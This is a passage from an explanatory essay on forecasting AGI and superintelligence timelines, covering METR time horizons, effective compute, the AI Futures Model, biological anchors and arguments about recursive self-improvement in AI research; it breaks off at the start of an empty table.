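The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%, and the same model would seem less than halfway to AGI.

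The researchers also chose to set 100% at the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. GPT-5's percentage would have been different if they had used an average adult or the best expert in each field. The scale stops at that level, so an AI that only just reached it and a superintelligence would both score 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra's success on FrontierMath could not earn any extra points.

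Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that can do all AI research without human help as a separate milestone from AGI, and they allow that it could come first. If it did, the most important change in the speed of progress might happen while the AGI score was still well below 100%.

### Counting the inputs

Researchers can also measure the inputs to AI development. The most important is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Unlike a test score, it has no maximum, and analysts can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

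Effective compute also counts better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year. In their estimate, cheaper hardware multiplies computing power by 1.5 each year and higher spending multiplies it by 2.5, for a combined factor of 3.75. The hardware trend has lasted about six decades and the spending trend about one. The combined factor is close to the growth in the largest training runs, which have used about four times as much compute each year. Better algorithms contribute another factor of 3, which brings the total to 11.25 before rounding. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and by a factor of ten billion in ten.

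The gain from algorithms is much less certain than the growth in hardware and spending. Analysts cannot count it directly, so they estimate how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one's performance on a test. For example, they have measured how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, has fallen. Effective compute therefore partly measures output, and it has the same weaknesses as the tests.

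Ho and colleagues used their combined ability scores to estimate the gain from better algorithms over a wider range of tasks. They studied three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms and data, so comparing them shows how much extra compute improves ability. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain a year, with a plausible range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. With the sixfold figure, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year. Across the whole range, a thousandfold increase in effective compute could take from 16 months to more than five years.

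The same study gives a rough conversion from compute to ability:

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *F* is the training compute, *k* is how strongly ability depends on compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. Because the formula uses the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase adds the same number of ECI points, about 9 with the average value of *k* and from about 7 to 11 across the three Llama families. At the average rate, gaining 18 points from compute alone would take a hundred times as much, and 27 points would take a thousand times as much.

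This makes the conversion into benchmark performance fairly predictable over the range studied. But the Llama models are much weaker than today's leading models, and *k* may change at larger scales. Genewein and colleagues note that such scaling laws have often predicted performance very well over a limited range, although some simple ones have broken down. The formula also only converts compute into points on a scale, and nobody knows where superintelligence falls on that scale.

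It is easier to predict how many copies of a model developers could run. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by a factor of four a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years, even if models never become more capable. With ten billion times as much effective compute, developers could in principle run more copies of today's models than there are people on Earth. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires outperforming tens of thousands of human experts. Whether the copies could do this together depends on how well they could divide up problems that no single copy can solve.

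## Forecasts that assume an endpoint

Forecasters can turn a rate of improvement into a date if they assume an endpoint for superintelligence or for an earlier milestone. They have done this mainly with the length of tasks AI can complete and the computing power used to train it.

### How METR measures task length

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The measurement has four steps:

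1. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no timings, it estimates how long a professional would need.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

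The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be four hours in this example.

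A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. People still can't safely hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The best horizons have risen from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 to 14 hours in 2026, according to Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he gave the figure in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. These figures are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of under two hours to more than 20.

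The imprecision grows near the top of the range because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR has no human timings for most of these longer tasks. If a model succeeds at many of them, the collection lacks tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail half the time. METR therefore warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times alone might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

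METR has since added tasks that it expects would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and paying people to spend weeks on each one costs even more.

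### Turning a horizon into a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster needs only one formula:

months to endpoint = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(endpoint ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 16 hours to 128 hours is an eightfold increase, which takes three doublings, or one year if each doubling takes four months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough for AI to automate all programming at an AI company, or whether it would need a horizon of a hundred years. The table shows how long it would take to reach each of these horizons, and one in between, from the current horizon of 16 hours. It gives results for the recent horizon doubling time of four months and the older one of seven.

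| Endpoint | Doublings needed | Months, if each takes 4 | Months, if each takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred working years) | 13.6 | 54 | 95 |

The largest endpoint is about 1,200 times the smallest, but AI would reach it only 40 months later at the faster rate and six years later at the slower one. If the required horizon is between a month and a century and the trend holds, a forecaster could conclude that AI will reach it within eight years without knowing where in that range it falls.

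Errors in the current horizon matter even less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. If METR's timings were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have used more skilled people on its harder tasks, an untested bias that could distort the doubling time too.

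The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the endpoint. Raising the doubling time from four months to seven delays the hundred-year endpoint by 41 months. With a four-month doubling time, raising the endpoint from a month to a century causes almost the same delay.

The formula also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings in METR's trend required much less improvement than others, and nobody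 has measured how hard the doublings from a month to a century would be.

### Whether the endpoint lies on the scale

Toby Ord objects that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. If the only question is how many hours to require, the forecast date is uncertain by only a few years. The objection is much stronger if AGI needs abilities that task length does not measure, because then no number of hours would be the right endpoint.

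*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes that stronger case. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. The essay compares METR's extrapolation to forecasting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. METR's original tasks also had precise instructions and answers a computer could check, whereas inventing a new kind of AI involves finding out what a good answer would look like.

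Readers who defended METR in the essay's comments replied that a measure can be useful for prediction without a theory behind it. A language model's average error predicts its performance on many tasks, though researchers cannot derive why from first principles. These readers also pointed out that METR found similar trends on its tidier and messier tasks. That similarity is good evidence that the trend will continue for work like METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about scientific discovery, because even the messier tasks were software tasks with a clear measure of success.

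Differences between kinds of work may not change the date much. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is five to seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach a given horizon in visual computer use only about two years after reaching it in software.

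The formula does not work for abilities that show no measurable progress. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of these tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The test designs provide no trend to extrapolate, and neither does GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

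Even the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. In METR's example, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job without any feedback. The existing results can't show which interpretation is right, because most projects that last for months involve working with other people and none of the tasks in METR's original collection did.

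### Whether the trend holds

AI may already be improving more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that the tasks AI could complete in the companies' own research were much shorter than the extrapolations implied, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on this work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Four months is a short time for measuring a trend, but if the gap persists, forecasters who use METR's doubling time will predict automation too early even if they choose the right endpoint.

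How far ahead to extrapolate is also a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted already. METR's long-run trend began in 2019, so by that rule it would last about seven more years, slightly less than it needs, at its slower rate, to reach a horizon of a hundred years. The four-month trend began only in 2024, so it would last another two or three years, long enough to reach a horizon of a working year but not a hundred years.

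There are reasons to expect a slowdown. Ord points out that developers increased their computing power partly by diverting existing chip factories to AI, which they can do only once. In December 2025 Kokotajlo attributed much of the recent acceleration to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He expected the expansion to slow once reinforcement learning used most of the computing power for training. But by April 2026 he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time, because new models had kept to the faster trend.

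### An endpoint at infinity

Some forecasters, including Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland on AXRP, argue that AGI would have an unlimited time horizon. If an AI is better than the best people at tasks of every length, it should succeed at nearly all of them. Its success rate would then never fall to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate stays finite forever, so the doublings must eventually get faster.

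Lifland also has an intuition that an AI has to learn many separate skills to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but may need only to get slightly better at planning and at noticing its own mistakes to get from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks, since those improvements help with every part of a long project.

The conclusion depends on how success is defined. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, and an AI could beat them at every length even if its success rate fell with length too. In METR's formula, the horizon *H* becomes infinite only if *b* falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder than short ones. Extrapolating from METR's human data suggests that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks of this kind, so it is strange to require 50% from an AI before calling it human-level.

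*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human participants. In the same notation, with *H*<sub>h</sub> and *b*<sub>h</sub> for the human curve, the two curves cross at the length *t*\*:

ln *t*\* = (*b* ln *H* − *b*<sub>h</sub> ln *H*<sub>h</sub>) / (*b* − *b*<sub>h</sub>)

AI's success has fallen more steeply than people's as tasks get longer, so *b* has been larger than *b*<sub>h</sub>. As the two values converge, the denominator shrinks towards zero and *t*\* rises towards infinity, even though the AI still fails at many long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the human participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

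This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. An accelerating curve fitted to it reached infinity in September 2026 if people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks, as estimated from METR's data, or in April 2027 if they complete 80%. METR had warned that its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, so the 22% estimate is probably too low.

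The human-relative measure has an endpoint, which METR's measure lacks, but an AI could beat METR's participants on tasks of every length without matching people at everything. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the slope of the weak human curve by the end of 2025, but a year later METR's staff still did not find the tests that AI models designed useful.

Accelerating growth also changes how much the endpoint matters. Suppose the first doubling from 16 hours takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time, the same time, or 10% more time than the one before:

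| Endpoint | Months, if doublings get 10% faster | Months, at a steady rate | Months, if doublings get 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 2,000 hours | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| 200,000 hours | 30 | 54 | 106 |
| Infinity | 40 | never | never |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...). This total depends only on the length of the first doubling and how quickly the doublings shorten. A horizon of one second would reach infinity on the same day as a horizon of one week. The curve therefore produces an early date even if today's AI is far less capable than METR's results suggest.

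Past data can hardly distinguish these curves. The dates they predict for a horizon of one working month are only three months apart, but their dates for a horizon of a century are more than six years apart. The choice of curve therefore determines most of the forecast before the forecaster considers the distance.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, together with a forecast based on METR's horizons. It released a more detailed successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The first milestone in the model is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimates its date as follows:

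1. It relates METR's horizon to effective compute instead of to the calendar, so that the horizon grows more slowly if investment in chips does.
2. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need. This determines the effective compute required.
3. The model projects computing power, the number of researchers and better algorithms, including the help that AI gives to AI research.
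4. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates.

The later stages of the model run from the automated coder to superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project describes the conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough, and many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

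The endpoint in step 2 is one of those guesses. In the 2025 forecast, Lifland required an 80% horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic required six weeks. Kokotajlo first required three years for an automated coder. He reduced this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

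The formula for steady growth gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Shortening every doubling by a month and a half removes 15 months if ten doublings remain. The faster trend therefore probably mattered more than the new endpoint. Kokotajlo changed the endpoint from three years to one after seeing what a new model could do, but no measurement had shown that one year was the better choice.

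The model is even more sensitive to whether the doublings get easier. One parameter sets how much the effective compute needed changes from one doubling to the next. In the first forecast, Lifland gave 45% weight to steady growth and 45% to accelerating growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In the new one, he gives about 90% to accelerating growth, with a wide range for how fast it accelerates. He sets the range mainly by judging how hard various increases in task length would be, and partly by checking the fit with past data. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. With Kokotajlo's other settings in December 2025, replacing accelerating growth with steady growth at the long-run rate moved his date from 2029 to 2034. Steady growth at the recent rate, with a doubling every four months,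 gave 2030 instead.

Corrections to the model have also changed the dates substantially. With Lifland's median settings and accelerating growth, the 2025 version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five extra years to a smaller boost from AI research assistants. The old version implicitly assumed that improvements to AI software would not get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the boost. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need to run experiments added another, and new estimates of the horizon trend accounted for most of the rest. The project acknowledges that these corrections changed its views more than new evidence did. Lifland then moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

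By August 2026 the project was looking for other endpoints. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to measure uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and to extrapolate the amount by which it exceeds 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that amount is 0.5, and one doubling would make them twice as fast. If an automated coder corresponded to a tenfold speed-up, it would be a little over four doublings away. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but they still have to choose the value at which the extrapolation ends.

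They also considered AI companies' revenue. In late 2025 the leading companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and the total was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. An endpoint of $10 trillion would come only about 20 months sooner. As with time horizons, the greater doubt is whether revenue can keep growing at that rate for six years, which no earlier industry of comparable size has managed.

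The project's dates moved sharply again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. That single estimate moved the forecast by more than a year, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

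### A model without time horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, tests whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions survive without its most sensitive parts. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa's has eight. He leaves out the time horizon because he thinks it is too poorly defined to show whether growth will accelerate. His endpoint is the automation of 99% of AI research and development, and the central equation is:

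*f* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*v*(ln *CS* − ln *E*)</sup>)

Here *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of the software, so *CS* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* describes how quickly further growth automates the rest.

A second equation determines how fast the software improves. Growth in computing power and human labour speeds it up, and so does automation, because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, people get through the whole list twice as fast. But improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

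Kwa's assumptions about *v* leave the remaining distance very uncertain. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires about a thousand times as much effective compute with the most optimistic value, and about 240 million times as much with the most pessimistic. But he assumes that effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year, so even without any further speed-up, the shorter distance would take less than three years and the longer one about seven and a half. Exponential growth narrows the range of dates here too, which is why his median of 2032 is not very sensitive to most of the parameters.

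Some of Kwa's assumptions push the date later. In his model, AI never automates the last fraction of the work and never gains an extra advantage from its research judgement. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down.

That exception leaves out many of the ways the date could be later. Kwa also had to estimate how much research AI had already automated in January 2026, and he used a range of 25% to 50%, based on other models and on asking around. If the true figure was much lower, or if the last tasks need abilities that do not improve with effective compute, AI would have further to go than his model allows. The model also stops at the automation of AI research, so it gives no date for superintelligence.

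### Endpoints from the human brain

Before METR's measure existed, forecasters who wanted an endpoint usually used the human brain. They estimated how much computation it performs and predicted when computers would match it. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, predicted dates in the late 2020s.

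Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain-like system rather than to run one. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used six estimates, or anchors. The lowest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, this comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The highest, about 10<sup>41</sup>, covers the brains of all our ancestors since nervous systems evolved. The other four fall between these and are based on the size of the brain or the genome and on how researchers train neural networks. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, hardware and better algorithms, and her median estimate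 for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050.

The highest anchor is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lowest. Effective compute would take 17 years to grow by that factor at tenfold a year, and 28 years at fourfold a year.

Developers have already passed the lowest anchor. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20 times the lifetime anchor, and several later models have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. None of these models has had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. Matching a child's computation was therefore not enough with the methods of the time, though this does not refute the report, because Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight.

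In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to 2040, partly because she had lowered the endpoint. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough, because it could soon produce the remaining capabilities. Forecasts from later models that also started from brain-based estimates have moved earlier too. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

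Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that AI would not use computation the way brains or evolution do, so the amount they use is no guide to the amount AI needs. In his view, the amount AI needs depends on undiscovered algorithms, and a single good idea could lower it enormously. Moravec had made a similar calculation decades earlier, and the first date he predicted for human-level AI had passed without it.

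Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the report was more useful for setting limits on the date than for pinpointing it. Developers with as much computation as evolution used could perhaps find intelligence by brute force, and better ideas would only make the task easier. The AI Futures Project defends the method's record, arguing that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did better than most of their contemporaries would have. This comparison is a limited test, because the dates Kurzweil and Legg predicted have not arrived yet.

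Karnofsky's defence is compatible with most of Yudkowsky's objection, since an upper limit gives little information about how much sooner AI might arrive. The date of the limit is also uncertain. From 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the evolution anchor is 15 years away if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, or 50 years away if growth slows to a doubling each year.

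## Missing steps and self-accelerating research

Extrapolating a trend to superintelligence assumes that AI will keep improving in much the same way until it gets there. Superintelligence could arrive later than projected if researchers need ideas that nobody has had yet, or much sooner if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he described the mistake of treating every success in AI as a step along a continuum that ends in human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Somebody who measured the monkey's height every minute would find a steady rise until it reached the top of the tree, but could not predict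 from the measurements where the rise would end.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, restated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, and the first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had welcomed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz champion Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI. In Mitchell's view, the recurring obstacle was common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that humans rarely put into words.

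The monkey comparison fits Deep Blue better than it fits today's models. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, while language models use one basic design to write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. This breadth is evidence against Dreyfus and Mitchell, but it isn't conclusive. A method that works for many abilities can still fail at a necessary one, and GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on long-term memory storage.

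Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot plan well in it. He left Meta to build systems that learn a model of the world. LeCun therefore believes that a step is missing and that he knows roughly what it is. If he is right, the time horizon could keep doubling for years without bringing human-level AI closer, and the date would depend on how soon his alternative, or somebody else's, starts to work.

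Ord has a more specific reason to expect missing steps. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he points out that recent leaps have mostly come in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. Few other skills can be checked this way. An AI learning to run a café profitably by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord also thinks researchers may need rare creative ideas, such as the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units, and that AI has not yet shown it can produce them.

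Ord remarks that one more layer of ability may remain, or ten. That range makes the date of superintelligence much more uncertain than a dispute about time horizons does. Because time horizons grow by doubling, reaching one ten times longer takes only three or four more doublings, but ten layers could take ten times as long as one. If researchers had to work through the layers in order and needed two years for each, ten would take twenty years.

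### The record of obstacles

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers are good at overcoming obstacles, and the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It lists several examples. For decades, computers could hardly tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until the neural network AlexNet greatly improved image recognition in 2012. Computers couldn't beat the best Go players until AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AI had trouble writing coherently in 2019, but a year later GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and produce convincing news articles. Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to overcome any remaining obstacles, if there are any, because private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012 and there were six times as many research teams.

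Later events partly support them. In July 2025 they named computer games as a current weakness because AI still struggled with *Pokémon*, which requires long-term memory and consistent planning. In 2026 AI became much better at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, although those are much shorter than *Pokémon*.

The same record is much less useful for predicting dates. AI went from visibly struggling with coherent writing to managing it in about a year, but nineteen years passed between Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go. A list of obstacles that researchers have overcome also leaves out the ones they haven't. The record gives good reason to expect that they will eventually overcome the next obstacle, but it hardly helps predict whether that will take one year or twenty.

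### How AI research could accelerate itself

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The loop is fastest in software, because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if nobody added any hardware.

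*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated workforce could be. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a research test, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. If AI reached expert level without costing more to run, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

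A larger workforce does not guarantee acceleration, because improvements also get harder to find. The balance depends on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version of the model, *r* is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the loop works like this:

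1. Software doubles in efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. The next doubling requires 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the last one, because improvements have become harder to find.
3. Twice as many researchers share that effort, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last one.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much effort and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, both the effort needed and the workforce double, so the pace stays the same.

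The table shows how this adds up over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months | 111 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months |
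| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1 week | 15 months |

Nobody can yet measure *r* accurately enough to choose between these rows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. The data therefore favour acceleration but are compatible with a slowdown.

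The estimates could also be biased in either direction. They come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips, which would make *r* too high. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. They also measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which is a crude measure.

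With average values from the three subfields, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 17 months of full automation. Their model makes the seemingly optimistic assumption that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast, because people duplicate one another's work. If it makes progress exactly twice as fast and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, so this assumption matters much less than whether *r* is above 1.

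### What could stop the loop

The calculation of *r* leaves out several things that could slow automated research, most importantly the limited supply of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other preliminary work rather than on the final training of its models. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to full scale, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

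Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. Chan and colleagues point out that this may not help, because the same algorithms let developers train larger models, and the experiments may have to grow with them. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

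AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

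Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines another limit, the time one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In the simplest story of an explosion, the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. But training a leading model can take three months or more. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and AI's abilities cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last.

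This does not rule out an extremely fast rise. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened each generation, then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. It could level off at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, all of which might be far below the highest possible intelligence.

In the interview, Ord says that an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. He doubts that programming is what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice important conceptual problems and invent new designs. Even if an AI could replace researchers at all of this, progress might flatten out as the problems became more complex.

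Anthropic has since produced some evidence on research judgement by comparing its models' choices about the next step in a research project with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is part of what Ord had in mind, but it is a much smaller task than inventing a new kind of AI.

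### How much research AI already does

Most of the evidence about automated AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Every figure in this table is self-reported, either by a company or by the workers who answered a survey.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
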